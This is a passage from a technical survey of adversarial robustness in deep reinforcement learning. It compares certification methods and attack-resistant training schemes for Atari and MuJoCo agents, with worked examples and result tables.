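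Adding more noise increases the radius by making the Q-values change more slowly, but also reduces it by moving the averages closer together. The best σ therefore depends on the game and the agent. Wu and colleagues compared nine training methods, measuring the radius over ten episodes of up to 500 steps. In Freeway, a RADIAL agent had its largest radius, 1.6, at σ = 1.0. Agents trained with the penalty of Zhang and colleagues had radii above 2.0 at σ = 4.0, which is four times the range from black to white, and their clean return did not fall. This may be partly because the agent in Freeway is a chicken crossing a road, and walking forwards is nearly always a reasonable choice. In Pong, where the paddle has to follow the ball, most agents could tolerate a σ of only 0.01 to 0.03.

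In each Pong rally, the certified radius was small while the ball flew towards the opponent, grew as the ball came back, and dropped again when the opponent missed. The agents were therefore hardest to mislead when their actions mattered most. Counting certified steps makes such an agent look more fragile than it is, because its action matters little at many of the uncertified steps.

### CROP's bounds on the return

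The second certificate, *global smoothing*, treats the whole episode as one calculation. The agent acts on a single noisy observation at each step, as in policy smoothing, and Wu and colleagues record the returns of 10,000 noisy episodes. An attacker with a budget of ε at each of H steps can use at most ε√H in total. One version of the certificate bounds the average return under attack:

average return ≥ average without attack − (highest return − lowest return) · √(2/π) · ε√H/σ

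This bound is worthless once ε√H exceeds 1.25σ, because the subtracted term is then larger than the range of returns. Wu and colleagues call this version too loose for practical use.

The other version bounds the median return, or any other percentile. The median under attack is at least as high as the return at percentile Φ(−ε√H/σ) without an attack. For example, with ε = 0.01, H = 500 and σ = 0.1, ε√H is 2.24σ and the percentile is 1.27. The 127th lowest of the 10,000 recorded returns estimates the bound, and about the 108th lowest gives a bound with 95% confidence. The method again stops working when ε√H reaches 3.43σ, where even the lowest recorded return is not low enough for that confidence.

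Wu and colleagues state in an appendix that the proof for global smoothing assumes the noise for the whole episode is known in advance, so it does not hold against an attacker who reacts during the episode. Kumar and colleagues' theorem closes this gap for the percentile bound, because the agent acts the same way in both methods and any attacker who obeys the limit at every step also stays within a total budget of ε√H.

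The third certificate comes from a search. For each state, the method for single actions can also calculate how large a change the attacker would need to make the agent take its second-best action, its third-best, and so on. Given ε, one can therefore list every action that the attacker might cause. The search tries all of them, moves to the states they lead to, lists the possible actions there, and continues to the end of the episode. The lowest return it finds is the certified lower bound. It may stop following a branch early if the rewards cannot be negative and the branch has already earned more than the lowest return found so far. To allow this, Wu and colleagues counted a lost ball as 0 instead of −1. (They write that they did so for Freeway, but only Pong has a ball.)

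Unlike global smoothing, the search takes the game's structure into account, so the bound doesn't fall if changing an action makes no difference to the score. In many cases the bound equalled the return under a PGD attack, so the worst case was known exactly for that starting state and number of steps. At ε = 1.2, for instance, the search guaranteed a RADIAL agent 2 points over 200 steps of Freeway with σ = 0.75, and 1 point with σ = 1.0. In Pong, it proved a bound above zero only for small amounts of noise and small attacks.

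The number of branches can grow exponentially. An attacker with two options at each of 20 steps may produce about a million different episodes. Some searches took four to five days, and Wu and colleagues searched only ten steps ahead in Cartpole and in a simple driving simulation. The method also requires a deterministic game that one can rewind, and the bound holds only for the state where the search starts. In such a game, an agent that had memorised a good series of actions would not need its observations, so the search works in the games that least need a defence.

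Confidence in the final bound also falls as the search grows. The estimate at each state has a 5% risk of error, and according to Wu and colleagues the confidence in the bound is 0.95^N, where N is the number of explored states at which an attack is possible. This falls below one half at 14 states. They reply that attackers can usually alter only a few observations, but their own threat model allows an attack at every step. Stricter estimates would solve the problem with a modest increase in the allowance for error in each average. For the estimates at 10,000 states to all hold together with 95% confidence, the allowance would have to rise from 0.012 to 0.025.

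The table compares the assumptions behind these certificates.

| Certificate | What it bounds | Attacker's l2 budget | Noise in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing | Probability of reaching a return, or expected return | Whole episode | One noisy observation per step |
| CROP, single actions | Size of change that leaves the action the same | Each step | Average over 10,000 noisy copies per step |
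| CROP, global smoothing | Average or percentile of the return | Each step | One noisy observation per step |
| CROP, search | Lowest return from one starting state | Each step | Average over 10,000 noisy copies per step |

A guarantee for a total budget of 0.2 over 200 steps also covers an attacker limited to 0.014 at every step, but the reverse does not hold.

### ReCePS and convex optimisation

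Mu and colleagues (2024) certified the expected return in another way, with a method called ReCePS. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) builds on ReCePS and describes how it works. An attack makes some episodes more likely and others less likely. Because the agent adds noise, the attacker's budget limits how much the distribution of episodes can change. ReCePS looks for the lowest average return among all distributions within that limit. No attack within the budget can push the average return below this value, so it is a valid lower bound. The true worst case may be better, because some of these distributions may be impossible for an actual attack to produce.

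The search is a convex optimisation problem, in which every local optimum is also the global one, and it reduces to a problem with very few unknowns. One common measure of difference between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, illustrates this. An attacker with a total budget of ε can cause a divergence of at most ε²/(2σ²), even if it reacts to earlier noise. If R is the return of a noisy episode without an attack, then for any positive number λ

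average return under attack ≥ −λ · ln(average of e^(−R/λ)) − λ · ε²/(2σ²)

One estimates the average of e^(−R/λ) from recorded episodes and picks the λ that gives the highest bound. If the return is 1 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise, and ε = σ, the best λ is about 0.41 and the bound is 0.62. Kumar and colleagues' formula gives 0.74 for the same case, so this measure gives a looser bound.

With unlimited test episodes and an l2 budget, no method that uses only the distribution of returns can improve on the bound given by Kumar and colleagues' formula, because there is a game in which that bound is exact for every score at once. With a finite sample, better estimates of the expected return are still possible. ReCePS also uses other measures of difference to cover attackers whose budget limits the total size of all changes (the l1 norm) or the number of values changed (the l0 norm).

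### The cost in clean return

Adding noise makes the task harder even without an attack. Wu and colleagues found that the clean return in Freeway fell quickly as σ increased for agents trained normally, on random noise, or on attacked observations, while their certified radius barely grew. Agents that already resisted small changes tolerated more noise and received larger certificates. The certificates apply to the agents only when noise is added.

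The simplest remedy is to train the agent with the same noise it will face later, as Kumar and colleagues did. This made training unstable in Freeway, so they trained five agents at each noise level and kept the best.

In *Breaking the Barrier*, Chung-En Sun and colleagues (2024) argued that existing smoothed agents still had low clean returns and weak robustness. They proposed two training methods designed for smoothing, S-DQN for agents that choose from a list of actions and S-PPO for continuous control. S-DQN places a second network in front of the Q-network to remove most of the noise, so that the Q-network receives observations close to those it was trained on. The certificate remains valid because, in the proof, everything after the noise is part of the agent.

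The training objective in CAMP (2025) instead rewards the agent for a larger certified radius at individual states, on the grounds that these radii help determine the guarantee for the whole episode. In the best case among several tasks, CAMP reached twice the certified expected return of its baselines.

Li and colleagues changed the agent's attitude to risk. Instead of the average return, their agents maximise

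(1/β) · ln(average of e^(βR))

with a negative β. For β close to zero, this is roughly the average return plus β/2 times its variance, so the agent gives up some return to avoid bad episodes. Take one agent that always earns 100, and another that earns 50 or 160 with equal probability (invented numbers). The second has the higher average, 105, but at β = −0.01 its score is only about 91.

They tested this on standard control tasks and on a problem of deciding when to replace a machine. Risk-averse training generally produced higher certified lower bounds than ordinary training, especially for large attack budgets. As the training became more cautious, the bounds rose and then fell, because the agents became too conservative. This happened whether they certified the average return or the risk-averse score.

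The bound based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence may explain why. Its first term is the risk-averse score with β = −1/λ, so an agent that scores well on it also gets a high certificate. A larger attack budget makes the best λ smaller, which means more caution. But each budget has a best amount of caution, and an agent that exceeds it gives up average return to avoid rare episodes that no longer have much influence on the bound.

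CAMP raised the certificates of reinforcement learning agents, rather than only calculating them, a year before Li and colleagues, who describe their own work as the first attempt to do so. The bounds from Li and colleagues allow the attacker's changes over the whole episode to be measured in any lp norm with finite p, but they don't cover the l-infinity norm, which most attack experiments use.

### What the guarantee requires

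A smoothing certificate applies only to the noisy agent, so the agent must add the noise when it is deployed. Without noise, the same network may be as fragile as any other. The attacker must also be unable to predict the noise. An attacker who knew the random numbers in advance could cancel them out, and the theorem of Kumar and colleagues does not cover that case.

In policy smoothing, adding the noise takes almost no extra computation, because the agent still runs its network once per step. The certificate took about an hour of play for one-point Pong and 11 to 13 hours for the full game. CROP's averaging is much slower, and Wu and colleagues needed two to nine seconds per decision for the 10,000 copies. That is far too long for a game or a robot that has to act several times a second.

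The environment must also match the one used for the test episodes. The certificate covers any observation attack within the budget, but not a slippery floor, a faster opponent or a different starting position. Small mismatches can greatly weaken the guarantee, since the bound depends on how often the agent succeeds without an attack. If the success rate fell from 0.95 in the tests to 0.85 in actual use, the rate that could be guaranteed at ε = σ would fall from 0.74 to 0.51. The certificate would still show 0.74, because the developers calculated it from the test episodes.

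## Training experiments in continuous control

Most research on robot control under attack uses MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and robots such as Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. Almost any change in the observation slightly changes the motor commands, so nobody can prove action consistency for these robots, only a bound on how much the action changes. A proof might show that the command to a knee motor stays between 0.25 and 0.35 throughout the perturbation ball, but it would not show whether the robot keeps its balance.

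Researchers have mostly trained controllers to resist attacks, then attacked them and measured how much return they kept. These measurements are upper bounds on the worst-case return.

### Why plain adversarial training disappointed

The obvious defence is to attack the agent while it learns, as Mądry and colleagues did with image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2020 on three robots trained with PPO, attacking the agent in either half or all of the training steps. The agents hardly learned to move. When tested without an attack, a normally trained hopper earned a return of 3,168, while the two adversarially trained ones earned 174 and 6. On Walker2d the return fell from 4,620 to −11 and −113.

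They had similar trouble with DDPG, an algorithm that learns a deterministic controller. Under the strongest attack, an ordinary DDPG hopper kept a return of 606, while the adversarially trained versions kept 41 and 24. (The clean returns printed for the agents attacked on half their steps are identical to those of the ordinary agents in all five tasks, which looks like a copying error.)

A likely reason is that an agent attacked from the start of training gathers little useful experience, because it keeps falling over and cannot learn which actions would have worked. The attack also had a poor objective. It searched for the false observation with the lowest value, which does not necessarily lead to a harmful action.

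Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2021, again training against an attack guided by a critic. This time the Walker2d agent did not collapse. It learned to walk and earned 4,058 without an attack, but only 733 under the strongest attack, less than the 1,086 of an agent with no defence. The Hopper agent also did worse than its undefended counterpart, while the HalfCheetah and Ant agents did somewhat better. Training against this weak attack gave little protection against stronger ones.

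### The SA penalty in PPO and DDPG

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proposed an alternative that adds a penalty to the training loss and never shows the agent a false observation during training. The penalty, called the state-adversarial (SA) regulariser, grows with the distance an attacker could move the agent's actions. It is based on their theorem that a small change in the action distribution can cause only a limited loss of return.

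For a PPO controller with mean action μ(s) and spread Σ, the training loss becomes

PPO loss + (κ/2) · sum over visited states s of max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

The MAD attack searches for the maximum. If a single motor's command has a standard deviation of 0.5 and an attacker can move its mean by at most 0.2, the state adds 0.08κ to the loss.

DDPG needs a small adjustment because its controller is deterministic, so any change of action, however slight, puts the two action distributions at a distance of 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the controller as if it added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to its action. For small shifts, the distance between the two distributions is then proportional to ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖/σ, and the penalty is the largest such value in the ball.

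In each round of training, the agent runs undisturbed and records the states it visits. The program then estimates the maximum for each state and adjusts the network to increase the return and reduce the penalty. It can estimate the maximum by following the gradient with added noise, which finds a real perturbation but may miss the worst one. It can also use a convex relaxation, which gives an upper bound. Reducing this bound also limits the true maximum, but sometimes penalises shifts that no attacker could cause.

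The convex version raised the hopper's return under the strongest of five attacks from 734 to 1,224, and Walker2d's from 914 to 2,076. The gradient version did slightly better on both. It also did best on Humanoid, a simulated human body with 376 inputs, where the return under attack was 6,074, compared with 884 without the defence. The defence also raised Humanoid's return when there was no attack, from 5,271 to 6,624, perhaps because the penalty makes learning more stable when there are many inputs.

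The DDPG agents also improved. In the simplest task, balancing a pendulum, the convex version kept the full return of 1,000 under every attack, while the ordinary agent's return fell to 92. The convex bounds also certified limits on how far an action could move, and these limits were a few times smaller than for the ordinary agents. However, Zhang and colleagues considered it impossible to certify the return itself for most tasks.

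The agent stays fragile if the weight κ is too small and barely reacts to what it sees if κ is too large. On the hopper, κ = 1 reduced the clean return to 1,436. Zhang and colleagues tried several values and kept the best. Andam and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the weight during training, raising it while the agent misses a robustness target and lowering it once the agent meets the target.

### ATLA: training against an attacker that also learns

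Making a network smoother cannot correct a risky plan. Zhang and colleagues illustrated this in 2021 with a grid in which an agent has to reach a target and avoid traps. They computed the best policy exactly, without a neural network, so there was nothing to smooth. An attacker who could make the agent observe any neighbouring cell instead of its own still made it run into a trap repeatedly, because the shortest path passed too close to the traps.

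Their remedy, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), lets the agent practise against an SA-RL attacker that improves alongside it. Each round has two parts:

1. The attacker's network stays fixed. The agent plays with altered observations, and PPO adjusts the agent to earn more.
2. The agent's network stays fixed. The attacker plays against it, and PPO adjusts the attacker to make the agent earn less.

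The agent learns only from the observations it receives. Letting it use the true states during training made the results worse, because it would not have them at test time.

Against a fixed attacker, the agent faces a problem with hidden states, so memory can help. On the grid, a policy with eight internal memory states almost cancelled out the attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave their robots an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from one step to the next. They then added the SA penalty. The table shows each part's contribution, measured by the lowest average return under six kinds of attack.

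| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PPO with LSTM | 784 | 1,259 | −886 | −513 |
| SA penalty, no memory | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| ATLA, no memory | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| ATLA with LSTM and SA penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA without memory outperforms the SA penalty on Hopper and Walker2d, but their figures show it doing worse on all four robots. Only ATLA with both memory and the penalty beat the penalty alone on all four. On Ant, which has 111 inputs, most of the improvement seems to come from the penalty.

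The attacker makes training longer. For the three smaller robots, ATLA took 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO. Robustness rose unevenly during training. The hopper's return under the Robust Sarsa attack fell from 3,181 after 80% of training to 2,244 at the end, which suggests that the agent had partly unlearned an earlier defence.

Sun and colleagues later replaced the attacker in ATLA with their own, PA-AD, to make PA-ATLA. The agents became much harder to defeat with PA-AD, but in some cases slightly easier to defeat with SA-RL. The PA-ATLA hopper kept a reward of 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under SA-RL, even though SA-RL is the weaker attack against most agents. Training against one attacker may teach an agent to resist mainly that attacker.

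### WocaR-RL: estimating the worst case without an attacker

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced WocaR-RL, a method meant to teach an agent to plan for attacks without the need to train an attacker. It trains a second value network, the worst-attack critic, which estimates the return that would follow an action if the best attacker altered every later observation.

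Suppose the agent takes an action, earns a reward r and arrives in state s′. An ordinary critic would add the discounted value of the action the agent normally takes there. The worst-attack critic first works out A(s′), the set of all actions that an attacker could cause in s′, and uses the worst of them:

target = r + γ · min over a in A(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a)

In an invented example, the reward is 5, γ is 0.99, and the agent's normal command in the next state, 0.3, is worth 200. The ordinary target is then 5 + 0.99 × 200 = 203. If an attacker could move the command anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, and the worst command in that range were worth 150, the target would instead be 5 + 0.99 × 150 = 153.5.

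The worst-case critic needs no new experience, since it can learn from steps the agent has already taken. With continuous actions, 50 steps of gradient descent approximate the minimum well. Training then pushes the agent towards actions that score well on both critics. The PPO version adds the worst-case value, multiplied by a weight, to the usual advantage. The weight rises from 0 to 0.8 during training (0.5 for Ant), so the agent learns the task first.

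The bridge and road example shows why this can change an agent's plan. Undisturbed, the robot earns 10 by the bridge and 8 by the road. Under attack, it earns 0 by the bridge and 6 by the road. Adding 0.8 times the reward under attack to the undisturbed reward gives 10 for the bridge and 12.8 for the road, so the robot takes the road. With the SA penalty alone, it would still take the bridge, but steer more steadily.

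WocaR-RL also includes the SA penalty, but gives more weight to states in which a bad action would greatly reduce the reward. For robots trained with PPO, the weight is the difference between the ordinary value of the state and the value of its worst action. Removing these weights made the HalfCheetah agent less robust.

In theory, the critic gives the exact worst-case return if A(s′) is exact, and a lower bound if A(s′) comes from a convex relaxation and so contains too many actions. In practice it certifies nothing, because the critic is a neural network with errors of its own, and rewards are rescaled during training, so its output does not have the same units as the return. Liang and colleagues found only that its estimates rose and fell with the return under PA-AD. It is also not entirely clear how they computed the bounds. The algorithm uses interval bounds, but the settings for the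 robots list PGD, which can miss actions that an attacker could cause and so make the critic overestimate the worst-case return.

WocaR-RL trained for 2 million steps on the three smaller robots, the same number as ordinary PPO. Liang and colleagues report that it cut training time by 50% on those robots and 32% on Ant, compared with the best earlier method. They also noticed that the robots moved differently. The PA-ATLA walker hopped on one leg, while the WocaR-RL walker lowered its body. They suggest that hopping may work against one particular attacker, whereas a low posture helps against many. This is plausible, but it is an impression from watching a few agents.

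### Returns as first reported, and after the next attack

The table lists the results in date order for the three robots used in most of these papers. The fourth column shows the lowest average return in the first published tests, with the attack that caused it. RS stands for Robust Sarsa. The ATLA agents have an LSTM and the SA penalty, and the SA agents are the convex version. The PA-ATLA figures come from the comparison by Liang and colleagues.

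| Method | Robot (ε) | Clean return | Lowest attacked return | Networks trained for the attacks, per agent | Training steps | Later lowered by PA-AD to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty, 2020 | Hopper (0.075) | 3,704 | 1,224 (RS with MAD) | 30 | 2 million | **856** |
| SA penalty, 2020 | Walker2d (0.05) | 4,487 | 2,076 (RS with MAD) | 30 | 2 million | **1,042** |
| ATLA, 2021 | Hopper (0.075) | 3,291 | 1,772 (SA-RL) | 130–230 | 5 million | **1,232** |
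| ATLA, 2021 | Walker2d (0.05) | 3,842 | 3,239 (RS) | 130–230 | 5 million | **1,224** |
| ATLA, 2021 | HalfCheetah (0.15) | 6,157 | 4,806 (RS) | 130–230 | 5 million | **2,576** |
| PA-ATLA, 2021 | Hopper (0.075) | 3,449 | 1,529 (SA-RL) | 230 | similar to ATLA | – |
| PA-ATLA, 2021 | Walker2d (0.05) | 4,178 | 2,248 (PA-AD) | 230 | similar to ATLA | – |
| PA-ATLA, 2021 | HalfCheetah (0.15) | 6,289 | 3,840 (PA-AD) | 230 | similar to ATLA | – |
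| WocaR-RL, 2022 | Hopper (0.075) | 3,616 | 2,390 (SA-RL) | 230 | 2 million | – |
| WocaR-RL, 2022 | Walker2d (0.05) | 4,156 | 2,722 (PA-AD) | 230 | 2 million | – |
| WocaR-RL, 2022 | HalfCheetah (0.15) | 6,032 | 4,269 (PA-AD) | 230 | 2 million | – |

PA-AD lowered every earlier figure. ATLA's return fell from 3,239 to 1,224 on Walker2d and from 3,765 to 220 on Ant. The new attack also changed how the defences compared. On HalfCheetah, ATLA had seemed far better than the SA penalty, with 4,806 against 3,028, but under PA-AD they kept 2,576 and 2,512, a difference too small to matter.

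Newer attacks do not always reduce an agent's return further. Robust Sarsa reduced the SA agent's return on Walker2d to 2,168 in the 2020 tests but only to 3,808 in the 2021 tests, where the learned attacker reduced it to 2,908. The agents in the two sets of tests have the same clean return and standard deviation, so they are probably the same agent. If so, the 2020 figure was still the valid upper limit on its worst-case return, and the 2021 comparison made the older defence look stronger than it was.

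### GRAD: training against a set of attackers

ATLA trains its agent against only the latest attacker, so the two can cycle through the same strategies. For example, an attacker might distort a robot's height reading until the robot learns to ignore it. If the attacker then switches to the speed reading, the robot could learn to ignore speed and rely on height again, so the first attack would work once more.

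*Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces GRAD, a method that treats training as a zero-sum game, in which whatever the agent loses the attacker gains. The game is only partially observable because the agent sees altered observations. GRAD trains the agent against a set of attackers and looks for an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side could gain much by changing its own. An agent at equilibrium would not benefit from dropping an old defence, because the old attack would then work again.

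GRAD mainly defends against temporally coupled attacks, in which errors drift slowly, so an agent with memory cannot simply average them out. Liang and colleagues report that GRAD was more robust than earlier methods in continuous control, under both coupled and ordinary attacks.

At an exact equilibrium, no attacker in the game could push the agent's return below the equilibrium value. But GRAD finds its attackers by reinforcement learning, which may miss the best response, so an agent may appear to be at equilibrium only because the search failed to find a stronger attacker.

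### PROTECTED: choosing a policy at test time

All the methods so far prepare a single agent for the worst case. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) questions whether this is the right goal. A real attacker may have to get past well-protected sensors and might manage only weak or occasional attacks. An agent prepared for the worst case then gives up return for protection it rarely needs.

The proposed method, PROTECTED, prepares several policies during training and adapts among them once the agent is in use. It keeps only policies that are *non-dominated*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well against every attacker and better against some. Consider three policies (with invented returns):

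| Policy | No attack | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 50 |
| C | 75 | 65 | 45 |

Policy B does better than policy C in every column, so C is dropped. A and B are both kept, since A is better without an attack and B is better under either attack. Training repeatedly searches for policies that would add something to the set, until there is a small collection to choose from.

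At test time the agent doesn't know which attacker it faces, so it has to learn from experience which policy works. That suits a robot that performs the same task many times and can tolerate a few poor attempts. It is less suitable if the first fall destroys the robot. An attacker who knows the defence could also behave harmlessly until the agent settles on policy A, and then attack at full strength.

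### Whether robustness costs clean return

PROTECTED assumes a trade-off between performance without an attack and performance under one. The experimental evidence for this is mixed. The SA penalty raised clean returns for Hopper and Humanoid but cut HalfCheetah's from 7,117 to 3,632. WocaR-RL had a clean return of 6,032 on HalfCheetah. Much of the loss therefore came from the SA penalty rather than from robustness itself.

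In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that no trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance is necessary. They prove that if no allowed perturbation changes which action is best, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best robust one. On this view, agents are fragile because standard training minimises average error and allows large errors in a few states, which an attacker can exploit. Their method for robots, CAR-PPO, therefore concentrates on the worst errors.

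The proof assumes a finite set of actions, as in Atari. For a robot, the best motor command usually changes a little whenever the state changes, so the condition will almost never hold exactly. The argument may still be roughly right where a slightly wrong command does little harm, but the theorem doesn't show this.

### Large budgets without a guarantee

Those who favour training over certificates point out that certificates do not cover attacks as large as those in these experiments. Liang and colleagues note that earlier proofs about single actions don't account for the states an attack may lead to, and don't apply to continuous actions. Smoothing does work with continuous actions, but only against much smaller attacks.

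In HalfCheetah, the attacker may change each of 17 readings by up to 0.15 at every step, which allows a total l2 distance of up to 0.62 per step and about 19.6 over an episode of 1,000 steps. Policy smoothing with 10,000 test episodes guarantees even odds only up to a distance of 3.43σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, so covering this attack would require a σ of at least 5.7. The readings are normalised to vary by about 1, and no controller could walk with that much noise. WocaR-RL's agent, which adds no noise, still averaged a return of 4,269 under the strongest attack tried at this budget.

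The objection is that the score of 4,269 depends on the attackers as much as on the agent. ATLA's 4,806 on the same robot had also survived well over a hundred attackers before PA-AD lowered it. Testing against more attackers of the same kind gives less assurance than it seems to, because they tend to miss the same weaknesses. The defences still helped, since PA-AD left the ATLA HalfCheetah with 2,576 and drove the undefended one below zero. On Walker2d the extra training helped much less, and PA-AD cut ATLA's lead over an undefended agent from 2,153 points to 420.

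## Training agents to keep the same action

One can sometimes prove action consistency for an agent that chooses from a short list of actions. This means that an attack inside the ball has no effect, because the agent still takes the same action. RS-DQN and SortRL aim for this by training a second network to copy an ordinary agent. Other methods, most of them for Atari games, train the Q-network itself to keep the same action under attack.

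### SA-DQN and its hinge penalty

Zhang and colleagues adapted their SA penalty to DQNs in 2020. For a DQN, the distance between action distributions is either 0 or 1, which gives training no slope to follow. Their method, SA-DQN, works with the Q-values instead. If a* is the action the agent prefers in the true state s, the penalty for that state is the larger of −c and

max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)]

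where c is a small positive constant. Say "down" leads "up" by 0.3 in the true state, but at some point in the ball "up" overtakes it by 0.1. The penalty is then 0.1, and training lowers it by restoring the lead. Once "down" leads by at least c throughout the ball, the penalty stays at −c and has no further effect. Its graph slopes down and then runs flat, which is why it is called a hinge penalty.

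The program can search for the maximum with PGD or bound it with a convex relaxation. Zhang and colleagues trained both versions on four games with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and ran each for 50 episodes. After training with the convex relaxation, they could prove that no perturbation within the budget would change the action in any visited state of Pong or Freeway, in 98.4% of states in Bank Heist and in 47.5% in Road Runner. They could not prove this for any state in any game after training with PGD.

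Yet the PGD version also kept all 21 points in Pong under a ten-step PGD attack. An action certification rate of zero therefore doesn't show that an agent is fragile, because PGD training does nothing to tighten the calculated bounds. In the other games, the convex version also did better under attack, scoring 44,732 points in Road Runner compared with the PGD version's 20,402. Raising the number of attack steps from ten to 50 did not lower the convex version's returns further. An older defence, which attacks half of the frames during training, left the agent with −21 points in Pong and 0 in Freeway.

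### RADIAL and overlapping ranges

The hinge penalty treats a confusion between two good moves like a confusion between a good move and a disastrous one. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, proposed RADIAL, which weights each possible mistake by its cost. For a DQN, it computes a range of Q-values for each action by interval bound propagation and penalises the overlap between the range of the action taken, a, and the range of every other action y:

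Σ over y of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)) · max(0, upper(y) − lower(a) + η)

upper(y) is the top of action y's range over the ball, and lower(a) is the bottom of action a's range. The first factor is the value lost by taking y instead of a. The second is the overlap plus a margin η, which RADIAL sets to half the lost value. The training loss weights the sum over y by 0.2 and the ordinary DQN loss by 0.8.

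The earlier Pong agent had Q-values of 0.9 for "down", 0.85 for "stay" and −0.8 for "up". If each could vary by 0.5 in either direction within the ball, the ranges of "down" and "stay" would overlap almost completely, but "stay" would add only 0.049 to the penalty because the two actions differ by just 0.05 in value. The ranges of "down" and "up" would not overlap, but the gap between them would be smaller than the required margin of 0.85. Because these actions differ by 1.7 in value, "up" would add 0.255. Training would therefore work mainly on keeping the range of "up" well below that of "down".

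According to Oikarinen and colleagues, SA-DQN penalizes the network unless the Q-value of the chosen action exceeds that of every other action by at least 1. The games they used limit the reward in a single step to 1, so the real difference between two actions is often much smaller. When it is, the network can satisfy the penalty only by distorting its Q-values. In one episode of Freeway, the SA-DQN agent consistently overestimated its return, by more than the RADIAL agent did.

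RADIAL starts from an agent that already plays well. Oikarinen and colleagues took the standard DQNs that Zhang and colleagues had released and trained them for another 4.5 million steps, with ε growing from 0 to 1/255. Including the standard training, this took 17 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same machine. Part of the difference comes from RADIAL's plain interval bounds, which take less computation but which SA-DQN cannot always use. When Oikarinen and colleagues trained SA-DQN with these bounds, it still won in Pong but scored 0 in Bank Heist.

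In some games, the clean return depends heavily on the size of the margin. In Road Runner, it fell from 44,495 to 20,385 when the margin was a quarter of the lost value instead of half.

### Greedy worst-case reward

The action certification rate does not measure return, and a single changed action early in a game can lead to a very different result. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, the *greedy worst-case reward*. At each step, the program

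1. calculates the range of Q-values for every action over the ball,
2. lists the actions that an attacker might cause, meaning those whose upper end reaches the highest lower end of any action,
3. takes the action on that list with the lowest Q-value, and goes on from the state it leads to.

The score is the total reward at the end of the game. Computing it takes only one pass through the game, whereas CROP's search follows every listed action at every step, which can take exponentially long.

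The method saves time but loses the guarantee. The score may be too low if the list includes actions that no real attack could cause, or too high if the greedy choice misses the most harmful plan. In the example of the bridge and the road, the greedy rule takes the road and records a reward of 6, although the true worst case is 0.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the greedy score with the full search in Freeway, where it was feasible to search the first 80 frames for the agent's first point. The two results agreed in every episode at three of five budgets. At the other two budgets, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy score was too high in the remaining three. This is encouraging, but an attacker has little opportunity to plan over so few frames with only one point at stake.

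### Results by game and budget

The table shows averages over 20 episodes. All the robust agents were trained with a perturbation budget of 1/255. The PGD attack takes ten steps, and its only objective is to change the agent's action from the one it would otherwise choose.

| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 5/255 | Greedy worst case, 1/255 | States certified, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
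| Pong | DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 | −21.0 | 0% |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Pong | RADIAL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.4% |
| Freeway | DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 | 30.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 33.3 | 99.8% |
| Bank Heist | DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
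| Bank Heist | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 | 1,197 | 97.6% |
| Bank Heist | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 | 1,345 | 98.1% |
| Road Runner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Road Runner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 0 | 60.2% |
| Road Runner | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 45,770 | 99.4% |

At the perturbation budget used in training, SA-DQN and RADIAL both nearly eliminated the damage from PGD, and RADIAL lost almost no clean return. The agents differ more at larger budgets, for which neither had been certified. In Pong, SA-DQN had the higher certification rate at 1/255 but lost almost every point at 5/255, while RADIAL still won every point.

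The measures differed widely in Road Runner, where SA-DQN kept 44,300 points under PGD but had a greedy worst-case reward of 0. PGD may have missed the harmful observations, or the bounds may have included actions that no attacker could cause. The table is not enough to tell which. Similarly, an ordinary A3C agent in Pong scored 21 points under PGD, even at 3/255, but had no certified states and a greedy score of −21.

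PGD is a weak test here because it tries to change the agent's action regardless of how much the new action lowers the return. Some returns rose under attack, including RADIAL's in Freeway, which Oikarinen and colleagues take as a sign that attacks on agents could be improved.

### What the certification rate covers

The proof for a single state is exact and holds however clever the attacker is. But the rate is a measurement, averaged over the states the agent visited in test episodes. For SA-DQN in Road Runner, one paper reported a rate of 47.5% and the other reported 60.2%.

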